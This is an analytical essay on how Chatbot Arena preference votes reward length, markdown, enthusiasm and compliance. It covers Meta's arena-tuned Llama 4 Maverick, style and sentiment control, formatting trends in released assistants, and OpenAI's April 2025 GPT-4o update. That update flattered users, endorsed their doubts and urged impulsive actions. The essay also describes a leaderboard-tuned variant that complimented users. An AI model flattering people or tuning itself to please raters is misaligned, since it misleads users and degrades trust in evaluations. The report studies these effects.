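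In the Arena data, Movva and colleagues found that markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold) appeared in 45% of pairs. Answers with more markdown than their rival had a win rate 19 points higher than answers with less, so the more formatted answer won roughly 60% of the time. LMSYS found a much smaller effect but measured something different. Movva and colleagues combined all three kinds of formatting and did not control for which model wrote the answer, so part of the 19-point gap may reflect stronger models using more formatting.

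Refusals had the largest effect, appearing in 16% of pairs and lowering the win rate by 31 points. Voters tended to vote against a model that declined a request, often when the other answer was toxic. Annotators in Anthropic's dialogue data instead favoured answers that deflected unethical requests.

Arena voters do not have an unusually strong preference for long or formatted answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly three preference datasets favour various traits. Arena data scored 0.16 for verbose answers and 0.08 for bold and italic text, about half as much as MultiPref (0.34 and 0.17). PRISM, a collection of conversations about values, scored 0.26 for verbosity but only 0.01 for bold and italics. A developer who replaced arena votes with MultiPref would still have data that favours long, formatted answers.

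Movva and colleagues then used the refusal feature to relabel the harmful training examples in which voters had preferred an answer that complied. Safety on RewardBench 2 improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance. The original votes had evidently taught the reward model to favour harmful answers. This is direct evidence that a reward model can learn a preference from ordinary arena votes without anyone planting it.

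A model trained on arena votes could learn a preference about Markdown in the same way as one about refusals. Markdown was less strongly linked to votes than refusals were, but it appeared in almost three times as many pairs. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if that feature doesn't cause the votes. But their relabelling experiment measured safety, not layout, so it doesn't show whether this happens with formatting.

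Researchers could use the 140,000 battles that Arena released in 2025 to test directly whether training on arena votes strengthens a preference for markup. They could train one reward model on the original votes and another on votes weighted so that, between answers of equal length from models of similar strength, the more formatted answer won half the time. Comparing the two on Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs would show whether the first had a stronger preference for markup, and training a policy on each would show whether the difference carried over into the policies' answers.

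### The luckiest of several equal variants

A developer can also use votes to select a model without training on them. To find out how often companies tested unreleased models, *The Leaderboard Illusion* collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. It attributed seven private variants to Amazon, ten to Google and 27 to Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterward. These attributions rely on the models' own answers, so a few may be wrong.

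If a company enters N equally good variants, their scores will still differ because each rests on a limited number of votes. The paper gives the standard error of a score from n votes against equally strong opponents as about 347 / √n Arena points, which is 11.0 points with 1,000 votes and 6.3 with 3,000. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will exceed the variants' true strength, on average, by the standard error times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

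| Variants | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The paper uses the upper bound √(2 ln N) in place of the expected maximum, so its estimate for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each is 18 points instead of 14.

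This excess comes from luck, so it shrinks as new votes accumulate. If the best of ten variants leads by 17 points after 1,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more after release, its expected excess in the combined score is a third of that, about 6 points.

Cohere tried the strategy in March 2025 by entering the same version of its Aya Vision 8B model twice. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. If the published margins are the usual 95% intervals, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059. Chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version to the other, but the paper does not describe how the versions' answers differed.

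### Variants that differ only in style

Suppose a company enters ten equally knowledgeable and accurate variants, and five of them have a style that voters like. The company wouldn't need to train them differently, because Arena lets providers choose a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the visitor's question. One prompt could ask for plain answers and another for detailed, formatted ones.

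LMSYS's August 2024 coefficients suggest an advantage of about 5 points for a one-unit lead in lists, 13 for a one-unit lead in lists, headers and bold together, and 22 for a half-unit lead in length. The table shows the approximate chance that one of the five styled variants gets the highest score.

| Advantage from style | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 69% | 80% |
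| 13 points | 89% | 98% |
| 22 points | 98% | Nearly 100% |

If style made no difference, the chance would be 50%. Even a 5-point advantage, too small for most visitors to notice, biases the company's choice.

When a company picks the model variant with the highest arena score, collecting more votes reduces the effect of luck but makes selection for style more reliable. A variant whose style voters prefer wins more battles, so more votes won't remove its lead. Style control would remove the part of that lead that comes from length and formatting, if the company chose by the controlled score. A friendlier tone or more emoji would still raise a variant's score.

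The paper's formula for variants that truly differ combines real differences in strength with luck. For 50 variants whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, with 3,000 votes each, the exact calculation puts the best score about 47 points above the average variant's strength. About 43 of those points reflect a real difference in how often the chosen variant wins, and only 4 come from luck. The paper counts all 47 as leaderboard inflation. That is too strong if voters preferred the chosen variant because it was more accurate, but fair if they preferred it because it used more bullet points. The votes alone don't show why voters preferred it.

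### Arena's reply and the revised rules

LMArena disputed several of the paper's findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and argued that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. The estimate is close to the 14 points calculated above for equal variants. Ties may explain some of the difference, since they make scores less noisy than the formula assumes. LMArena also objected that the paper's simulated gain of more than 100 points came from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. The objection is fair, and the paper gives a gain of 100 points for ten variants but 50 points for twenty.

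LMArena also argued that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements", and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the styled variants gain 13 or 22 points and keep them with no improvement in accuracy, which weakens this argument. The Logic quotes LMArena as saying that these tests are meant to find "which variant our community likes best", which may not be the most accurate one.

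LMArena pointed out that the 112% gain in the fine-tuning experiment was measured on ArenaHard, which uses 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, with no human votes. The paper had defended ArenaHard by citing its 98.6% correlation with human rankings on Arena. A correlation across existing models does not guarantee that human voters would reward a model newly trained on arena data as much as the judge did. Feuer and colleagues also found a lower correlation, 0.81, among their eight leading models.

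The dispute over data shares is mostly about definitions. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of undercounting by leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, and noted that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI.

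The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first public statement avoided the point that interested him most, which was that a company can test dozens of models, publish the best score and quietly withdraw the rest. Sara Hooker, the paper's senior researcher, told BetaKit that the benchmark had "a clear pattern of unreliability in rankings". In their slides for the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues still listed private testing and the risk of overfitting among their main findings. They again supported the overfitting claim with ArenaHard win rates, which did not answer the objection about human votes.

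Arena did change some of its rules. Before the dispute, it announced the score of a model tested before release once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. The leaderboard policy that LMArena (2025) published in September marks the score of every model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes, however many variants the provider tested, but does not specify how many votes are enough. The policy also states that all providers may test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and commits Arena to a public list of retired models.

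Arena did not adopt the paper's two strictest proposals, publishing every variant's score and limiting each provider to about three private variants at a time. Under the September policy, Arena shares a private variant's results only with its developer and then removes the variant from the site. The April 2026 version still allows these private tests. The preliminary label deals with lucky scores, but outsiders cannot see the losing variants, so they cannot check whether the winner differed from the losing variants in accuracy or only in style.

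## Llama 4 Maverick's arena version

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised it with the Arena score of a different version. This gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a variant tuned for Arena's voters with the model the company released.

### The events of April 2025

Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second on the leaderboard, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta's small print described this version as "optimized for conversationality", which TechCrunch reported first, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

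People who tried the public model soon found that it behaved differently from the arena version. Nathan Lambert wrote in *Llama 4* (2025), a 7 April post in the Interconnects newsletter, that the difference remained even when people used the system prompt Meta recommended. He objected that Meta had based its main marketing claim on a model it had not released.

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied the same day, telling The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions. He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to the services hosting the models, which needed time to stabilise their implementations. Hosting problems could explain complaints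 about the public model, but not why it differed from the arena version, since Meta had already said that the two were not the same.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena said it would release more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, add the downloadable Maverick to the site, and update its leaderboard policies. It also said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

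By 12 April the public Maverick ranked 32nd on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad*, a blog post, placed it just ahead of GPT-4o-mini. The experimental version seems to have left the leaderboard within days. A screenshot of the top rows that Willison published on 17 April does not include it, although a score of 1417 would still have put it second.

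Arena voters ranked the public Maverick 32nd, but it did fairly well on tests with known answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs standard tests on models, put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its combined index. The rank also does not mean that the model was poor, because scores in the middle of the table are close together. The Decoder noted that some older models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was widely used.

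The gap between the two versions can be estimated using a copy of the leaderboard from about March 2025, in which a model ranked 28th scored 1283. If the public Maverick scored about 1275, the experimental version was about 140 points ahead and would win about 69% of battles between them.

### How the two versions' answers differed

The Decoder reports that the experimental version's answers in the released battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often contained emoji, but it gives no counts. FastML's example is an answer that uses family reunions to explain attention in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Lambert called the arena version's character "juvenile" and said the public version had "a reasonable tone".

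*Feedback Forensics* measures the difference by giving a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two answers to the same prompt and asking which shows a given trait more. It reports a "strength" between −1 and 1, which is agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) multiplied by the share of pairs with a clear choice. Because the paper sets chance agreement at one half, strength equals the share of pairs in which the arena version showed the trait more, minus the share in which the public version did. Pairs without a clear choice count for neither version, so the strength alone gives only a range for the arena version's share.

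| Trait | Strength | Pairs in which the arena version showed it more |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | 97% to 98.5% |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | 96% to 98% |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | 95% to 97.5% |
| Friendlier | 0.92 | 92% to 96% |
| Compliments the user more | 0.92 | 92% to 96% |
| More formal | −0.37 | At most 31.5% |
| More concise | −0.75 | At most 12.5% |

The arena version showed most of these traits more strongly on almost every prompt, so its style hardly depended on what the user had asked. The figures don't measure the size of the differences, because an answer ten words longer counts the same as one a thousand words longer. A language model also made the comparisons, though it seems unlikely to have been wrong about length or bold text this often.

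### How much of the gap length and formatting could explain

A gap of about 140 points is too large to be luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private Meta variants before the launch, but choosing the best of 27 equally good models with 1,000 votes each raises the score by only about 20 points.

Style control moved the experimental version from second place to fifth and lowered its score from 1417 to 1307. Most of that 110-point drop was common to the leading models. On raw votes, fifth place in mid-April required a score of about 1400, so scores near the top were roughly 90 points lower after the correction, and the experimental Maverick lost only about 20 points relative to the other leaders. Several of those models also wrote long, formatted answers, so its loss relative to the plainer public Maverick was probably larger.

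LMSYS's August 2024 coefficients give another rough estimate. A one-unit lead in length and in all three kinds of formatting adds about 56 points. With the invented standard deviation of 0.3 from the earlier examples, an answer five times as long as its rival would lead by 2.2 units of length, which would add 96 points, or 109 with the same formatting lead. Length and formatting could account for two-fifths to three-quarters of the gap, depending on how long the answers were. The estimate also assumes that a coefficient based on ordinary differences in length still holds for extreme ones.

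### Sentiment control

Style control had no term for enthusiasm or praise, the other traits on which the two versions differed most. Later in April, Chen and colleagues added such terms in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and called the extended method sentiment control. They counted the emoji in each answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the chatbot's side of each conversation with one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. They defined "very positive" as extremely enthusiastic and highly encouraging, "neutral" as calm and factual, and "very negative" as angry or sarcastic. They also told the model to ignore the user's messages and how positive the subject itself was. The post reports no check of these labels against human ones.

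They fitted the regression twice, first with the length and formatting features of style control and then with emoji and tone alone.

| Feature | With length and formatting | Emoji and tone alone |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

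Emoji had almost no effect in either version. If the experimental Maverick gained votes with its emoji, it was probably because of the cheerful tone that came with them.

Every conversation has exactly one tone, so the differences between the tone coefficients matter more than their individual values. With length and formatting in the regression, the coefficients for very positive and neutral differ by 0.0543. If that is the effect of switching an answer from one tone to the other, it equals about 9 Arena points, or a win rate of 51.4%. The effect would be larger if Chen and colleagues divided each tone feature by its standard deviation, as LMSYS seems to have done with length. If the standard deviation were 0.5, it would be about 19 points. Either way, the effect is small compared with that of length, which had a coefficient of 0.238 in the same regression.

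Chen and colleagues report that after the adjustment, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose noticeably. The new regression keeps the earlier terms for length and formatting, which account for part of this movement. Those terms alone had moved Maverick from second to fifth and, in Willison's screenshot of 17 April, Grok 3 from joint second to fourth.

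### Cheerful answers and cheerful questions

Chen and colleagues also published a table in which each cell gives the percentage of battles that the row's tone won against the column's tone.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
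| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, and very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues concluded that voters tend to prefer emotional expression, positive or negative, to dry or purely factual answers. The table only partly supports this, since neutral answers beat negative ones 64% of the time.

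The win rates also overstate the effect of tone. A 64% win rate for very positive over neutral corresponds to 98 Arena points, several times the 9 to 19 points from the regression. The table doesn't control for which models were competing or how long their answers were, so part of the apparent benefit of a positive tone may come from stronger models or fuller answers. Refusals may also make a negative tone look more harmful than it is, if Gemini labelled some of them as dismissive and so as negative, because Movva and colleagues found that Arena's voters heavily penalized refusals.

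The regression can remove the effect of each model's average strength, but not the effect of the question. Chen and colleagues noticed this when they saw very negative answers beat neutral ones. Some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them (insult them for fun) and then vote for the model that plays along.

Both answers in a battle respond to the same question, so the question's tone alone can't favour either side, but the question does affect whether the answers differ in tone. Suppose users ask to be roasted in 50 of 1,000 battles. One model obliges and the other politely declines each time, and the insulting answer wins 70% of these battles. In the other 950 battles, both answers are neutral. The table would then show very negative answers beating neutral ones 70% of the time, because the only very negative answers in the data are the ones users asked for. An insulting answer to a question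 about tax would presumably lose almost every time, but the data contains no such battle.

The same applies to cheerful answers, though less strongly. Models may write enthusiastically when a user shares good news and plainly when a user asks for a definition. If so, the 64% describes enthusiasm only where models tend to use it, and doesn't imply that a model could gain as much by being enthusiastic everywhere. Separate tone coefficients for different kinds of question would help, but a randomised trial of tone would be a better test.

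The experimental Maverick was more enthusiastic than the public version on at least 95% of prompts, which makes its ranking close to a test of how voters respond to constant enthusiasm. It still reached second place, so the enthusiasm can't have lost it many votes overall. But its answers were also much longer and more heavily formatted, and the votes don't isolate the effect of each feature.

### What Meta has disclosed

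Tuning evidently made a great difference to Maverick's votes. On 1 May, Willison quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a Maverick that would rank near the top of the leaderboard, and that the released model had "no tuning for that at all". His claim goes further than Gabriel's statement in April, which presented the good Arena result almost as a side benefit of an experiment with chat. Zuckerberg was explaining why Meta no longer gave such benchmarks much weight, so he had a reason to make the leaderboard sound easy to beat, but the large gap between the two versions' ranks supports him.

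Neither statement describes the tuning. In its launch post, Meta explains how it trained Maverick in general. After initial training on text, images and video, the model went through light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning on increasingly hard prompts, and finally light DPO to handle "corner cases related to model response quality". Meta doesn't say in the post how the experimental version's training differed, or how it rewarded good conversation during reinforcement learning.

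Meta could have trained the experimental version on people's votes, from Arena or elsewhere, or with a reward model that imitates voters. Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that online training can add a lot of formatting even if nobody deliberately introduces a preference for it. Arena also lets companies choose a system prompt, so instructions to be chatty and encouraging may account for some of the model's style. Zuckerberg's word "tune" suggests training, but people use the word loosely. Meta had many variants on the site and may have relied partly on picking the one voters liked best.

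Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, read the released battles and found the winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad". In *Llama does not look good 4 anything* (2025), he concluded that Llama 4 was a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. He left open whether Meta had optimized for Arena itself or for some similar ranking during fine-tuning. He found no proof of outright cheating, and his explanation fits the evidence better than that accusation does.

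Voters and critics may have disagreed because critics read many more of Maverick's answers. A voter typically sees one, next to a rival's, and may find its warmth and detail pleasant. Critics read many in a row, and the repeated compliments become tiresome. If so, battles measure first impressions, and people who use an assistant every day might judge it differently. Voters and critics may also simply have different tastes. Mowshowitz himself wondered whether people really do prefer such answers.

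Nobody outside Meta can test whether the experimental version was less accurate than the public one, because Meta did not release it. Researchers could still use the released battles to estimate what share of its votes came from style alone. They would rewrite its answers in the public version's plainer style, keep every fact, and show them to new voters against the same rivals. If the rewritten answers lost most of the advantage, the tuning had worked mainly through style. If they kept it, voters had liked something in the content, such as better examples or a closer fit to what the user wanted.

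### Arena's listing rule

The Verge noted that Meta's entry did not explicitly break LMArena's rules. LMArena complained about disclosure in its statement. It did not object to tuning a model for human preference, and could hardly have done so, since the site measures that preference.

Under the policy LMArena published on 8 September 2025, its leaderboard lists only models that are generally available to the public. A model qualifies if its weights are open, if developers can reach it through an interface with transparent prices and documentation, or if people can use it in a widely accessible service such as ChatGPT. The experimental Maverick would have met none of these criteria in April. Companies can still test such versions privately, but LMArena won't list the scores.

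A model needs to meet only one of the rule's three conditions, so a company could still run a chat-tuned version in its own app, have Arena list that version, and release the weights of a plainer one under almost the same name. The listed score would belong to a model that people can use, but developers who download the weights could be as surprised as Maverick's first users were. Companies can also choose the system prompt that their listed model uses on Arena, and the policy does not require them to use the same one in their products.

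## Formatting in released assistants

The Maverick version that Arena's voters rated highly was never released to the public, so its answers don't show how widely used assistants write. Researchers have measured the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models and found large differences between developers, and sometimes between successive versions of the same assistant.

### Ten models against GPT-4o

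*Feedback Forensics* gave ten models 500 English prompts that users entered into Chatbot Arena in the summer of 2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each answer with the answer OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to the same prompt. The scores use the same −1 to 1 scale as the comparison of the two Mavericks, so a positive score means the model showed the trait more often than GPT-4o.

| Model | Bold and italics | Structured formatting | Numbered lists | Verbosity | Emoji |
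|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.29 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.50 | −0.63 | −0.41 | −0.85 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.43 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.58 | 0.05 |
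| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.74 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

Claude models went from using less bold than GPT-4o to using more, though their answers stayed about as long as GPT-4o's. Gemini models used a lot of bold throughout. OpenAI's chat models changed most. GPT-5-Chat used much more bold than GPT-4o, but its successor GPT-5.1-Chat used less and wrote the shorter answer on at least 85% of prompts.

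The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of their scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same answers, its scores for bold were within 0.14 of Gemini Flash's for every OpenAI and Google model. The two judges disagreed far more about tone, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro −0.22 and 0.47 for politeness. A third judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared three of the models with GPT-4o on 333 prompts each. It scored GPT-5.3-Chat at −0.07 for bold, Opus 4.7 at 0.11 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.28. The order was the same, but the gaps were much smaller.

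### Counting markup in essays

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics and used a program to count headings, bullet points, bold passages and numbered lists, which avoids the problem of judges. GPT-4.1 produced 6.27 formatting elements per 1,000 words, GPT-4o produced 5.38, and the newer GPT-5.4 produced none. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 6.15 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.96.

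Gemini 2.5 Pro used more bold than GPT-4o on most arena prompts, but produced only 0.85 features per 1,000 words in Freeburg's essays, about a sixth of GPT-4o's rate. The essay figure is rough because Freeburg could run Gemini on only three topics. Still, a model may format answers to how-to questions heavily and write essays in paragraphs, so no single number describes its formatting.

Length varies with the task too. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) found that ten models, the newest from 2024, usually wrote substantially more than the reference answers in several datasets. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) gave models from 2024 and 2026 the same essay prompts on subjects such as climate and maths anxiety, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. GPT-5.4 Mini reached the limit in 4% to 16% of its answers, depending on the topic, while every other model did so in under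 0.5%. The terse style of OpenAI's recent chat models evidently does not extend to all its models.

Formatting habits also differed between developers in the previous generation. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, took answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and replaced all the text with "xxx", leaving only the markup. A classifier still identified the model behind an answer 73.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers often had no bold or headers, which was less common in the other models' answers.

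### Votes and the direction of change

Some assistants became plainer and others used more bold after mid-2025, when Arena made style control the default and so reduced the benefit of length and markup. If companies shaped their assistants mainly to win arena votes, the assistants should have become plainer. GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat did. GPT-5-Chat, released in August 2025, used more bold than any other OpenAI model in the comparison, although OpenAI may have settled its style before the switch. Claude models used more bold after the switch, and Gemini models barely changed.

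GPT-5.3 is also a poor example of a model tuned to please voters. On the French leaderboard it ranked 47th on raw votes and first after style control. If that was the chat version measured above, its answers were shorter and plainer than most, which explains the jump. OpenAI released it anyway, so the company either gave little weight to such votes or had other reasons for wanting short answers.

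### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI intended some of ChatGPT's formatting. On 8 May 2024, it published the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2024). The document describes a setting called "interactive", on by default, under which the assistant uses markdown and a chatty style. When the setting is off, the assistant uses minimal formatting by default, which suits programs that process the answer.

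OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" as a default. OpenAI later added a section on appropriate style to the Spec, with neat bullet points, concise code snippets and voice conversations as examples, which suggests that the right format depends on the setting. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior".

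OpenAI has also announced a change in the other direction. In a tweet on 27 March 2025, which Willison reproduced, it listed "Fewer emojis" among the improvements in a GPT-4o update. The updated model had just reached second place on the leaderboard. OpenAI gave no reason for the change in the tweet. Arena found in a regression a few weeks later that emoji had almost no effect on votes, so OpenAI probably lost few votes by reducing them.

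Freeburg cites a 2024 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had responded to user preference by adjusting how often ChatGPT uses em dashes. Em dashes are punctuation, not markup, but the post is evidence that OpenAI tunes small typographical habits to users' taste. Freeburg does not say how OpenAI measured that taste.

### Anthropic's instructions against lists

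In the chat app system prompts published on its *System prompts* page, Anthropic instructs Claude to use the minimum formatting that makes an answer clear and to avoid excessive bold and headers. It also tells Claude to write lists within prose as ordinary sentences, of the form "some things include: x, y, and z".

Synowiec, in *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, found that Anthropic kept the rules on lists and bullets through successive revisions but removed others, including some detailed markdown specifications. Breunig (2026), in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt*, compared that prompt with its predecessor, using a leaked copy. The older prompt, for Claude Fable 5.0, still limited lists, headers and bold to cases such as a direct request from the user.

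In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggests that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model did before its developer told it not to, just as warning signs usually go up after somebody has done something foolish. On this reading, Claude tends to use more bullets after training than Anthropic wants in its app.

The measurements support him to some extent. *Feedback Forensics* tested models through OpenRouter, a service for developers where the chat app's system prompt normally does not apply, and found that Claude's use of bold rose from version to version. Instructions also reduce markup effectively. When Freeburg asked for flowing prose with no markdown, markup fell to zero in eleven of his twelve models and to 0.9 per 1,000 words in Claude Haiku 3.5. People who use Claude in the app may therefore see much plainer answers than the table suggests,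 but none of these studies measured answers under the app's prompt.

The instruction is weaker evidence about where the habit came from. Anthropic would write the same rule whether Claude had learned to use bullets from paid raters, example answers or web pages. A team revising a long prompt may also keep a rule that is no longer needed because it does no harm. Synowiec infers that the list rules proved useful because they were kept, which is plausible but untested. Anthropic could check by running each new model with and without the rule and counting the bullets.

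If anything, the rule pulls against the votes. More formatted answers win more often on Arena, and Anthropic tells its assistant to format less.

### Sources other than arena votes

Some of the formatting habit may predate any training on preferences. Freeburg compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned only to continue text, with the chat version that Meta made from it. The base model produced 28 markup features in 8,186 words and the chat model produced five in 9,241, so Meta's later training had reduced the formatting. However, the comparison is noisy, because the chat model produced 1.91 features per 1,000 words in Freeburg's main test, more than three times its rate here.

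Sun and colleagues, by contrast, think base models mostly write plain text, because the classifier that saw only markup did little better than chance on their output. They prompted the base models with web text, which may rarely call for headings, whereas Freeburg asked for essays.

Formatting habits also come from the example answers that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. In its account of how it trains ChatGPT, OpenAI mentions "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's habits without anyone voting for them. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. When they fine-tuned one base model separately on answers from Llama and from Gemma, the classifier told the two resulting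 models apart with 98.9% accuracy.

These tests used the full text of the answers, so they show that style in general carries over, but they don't measure how much of the markup does. In another test, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without any answers from Grok-2, then used it to assign each of Grok-2's answers to one of the five remaining models. It assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. xAI may have trained Grok on text from ChatGPT, or Grok may have resembled ChatGPT more than it resembled the other four models.

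Annotators who label data for developers could have an even stronger effect than arena voters. The agreement figures in *Feedback Forensics* can be converted into the share of choices that went to the answer with more of a trait, among pairs of answers that differed in that trait.

| Trait | Arena voters | MultiPref annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Bold and italics | 56.5% | 76.5% |
| Structured formatting | 62% | 75% |
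| Verbosity | 58% | 67.5% |

When two answers differed in how much bold they used, MultiPref's annotators chose the one with more bold about three-quarters of the time, and Arena's voters chose it little more than half the time. The two datasets contain answers from different models to different questions, and neither figure controls for answer quality, so part of the gap may come from differences in the data rather than in people's preferences.

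MultiPref also has labels from experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo on the same pairs. On the −1 to 1 scale, the preference for longer answers was 0.30 to 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The preference for bold was 0.15 to 0.17 in all four sets of human labels and 0.21 for GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing the human labels with GPT-4 Turbo's would have somewhat increased the preference for formatting.

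The chat interface supplies a further motive. Developers may train for markup simply because web chatbots can display it, as *MDEval* points out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Product feedback is the source with the best public documentation, because OpenAI explained in unusual detail how an update went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which it says removed much of the harm, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about a day.

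OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes how the company trains such updates. After fine-tuning on example answers, it runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The result depends on how the signals are weighted. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

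Changing only the weights can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer's total is 0.14 lower, so training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its total is 0.02 higher, so training encourages it. Online training then repeats this small advantage over many rounds.

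Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test against the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage and launched based on the user data, a decision it later called wrong. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback.

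OpenAI therefore used user approval twice, as a reward during training and again when deciding whether to release the model. This is the best evidence that users' reactions can shift a deployed assistant, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says that each change "may have played a part", and has not published results from a training run without the feedback signal. The memory feature also made flattery worse in some cases.

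Feedback from ChatGPT's own users, not from Arena, helped make a ChatGPT model more agreeable and flattering. OpenAI reports no change in bold, lists or length. Formatting could spread in the same way, perhaps more easily, because OpenAI's Model Spec discourages flattery but has asked for markdown in chat since its first version. Nobody has published a test of this. OpenAI's A/B tests also collect preferences between answers shown side by side, as Arena does, so the company has little need for Arena's votes.

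### What developers have confirmed

Meta has come closest to confirming a direct link with Arena, through Mark Zuckerberg's remark about tuning a version of Maverick for the leaderboard. By his account, Meta never released that version. In the same interview, which Willison excerpted, he said that Meta guides the models people use mainly by what they report about its Meta AI product and by their "revealed preferences".

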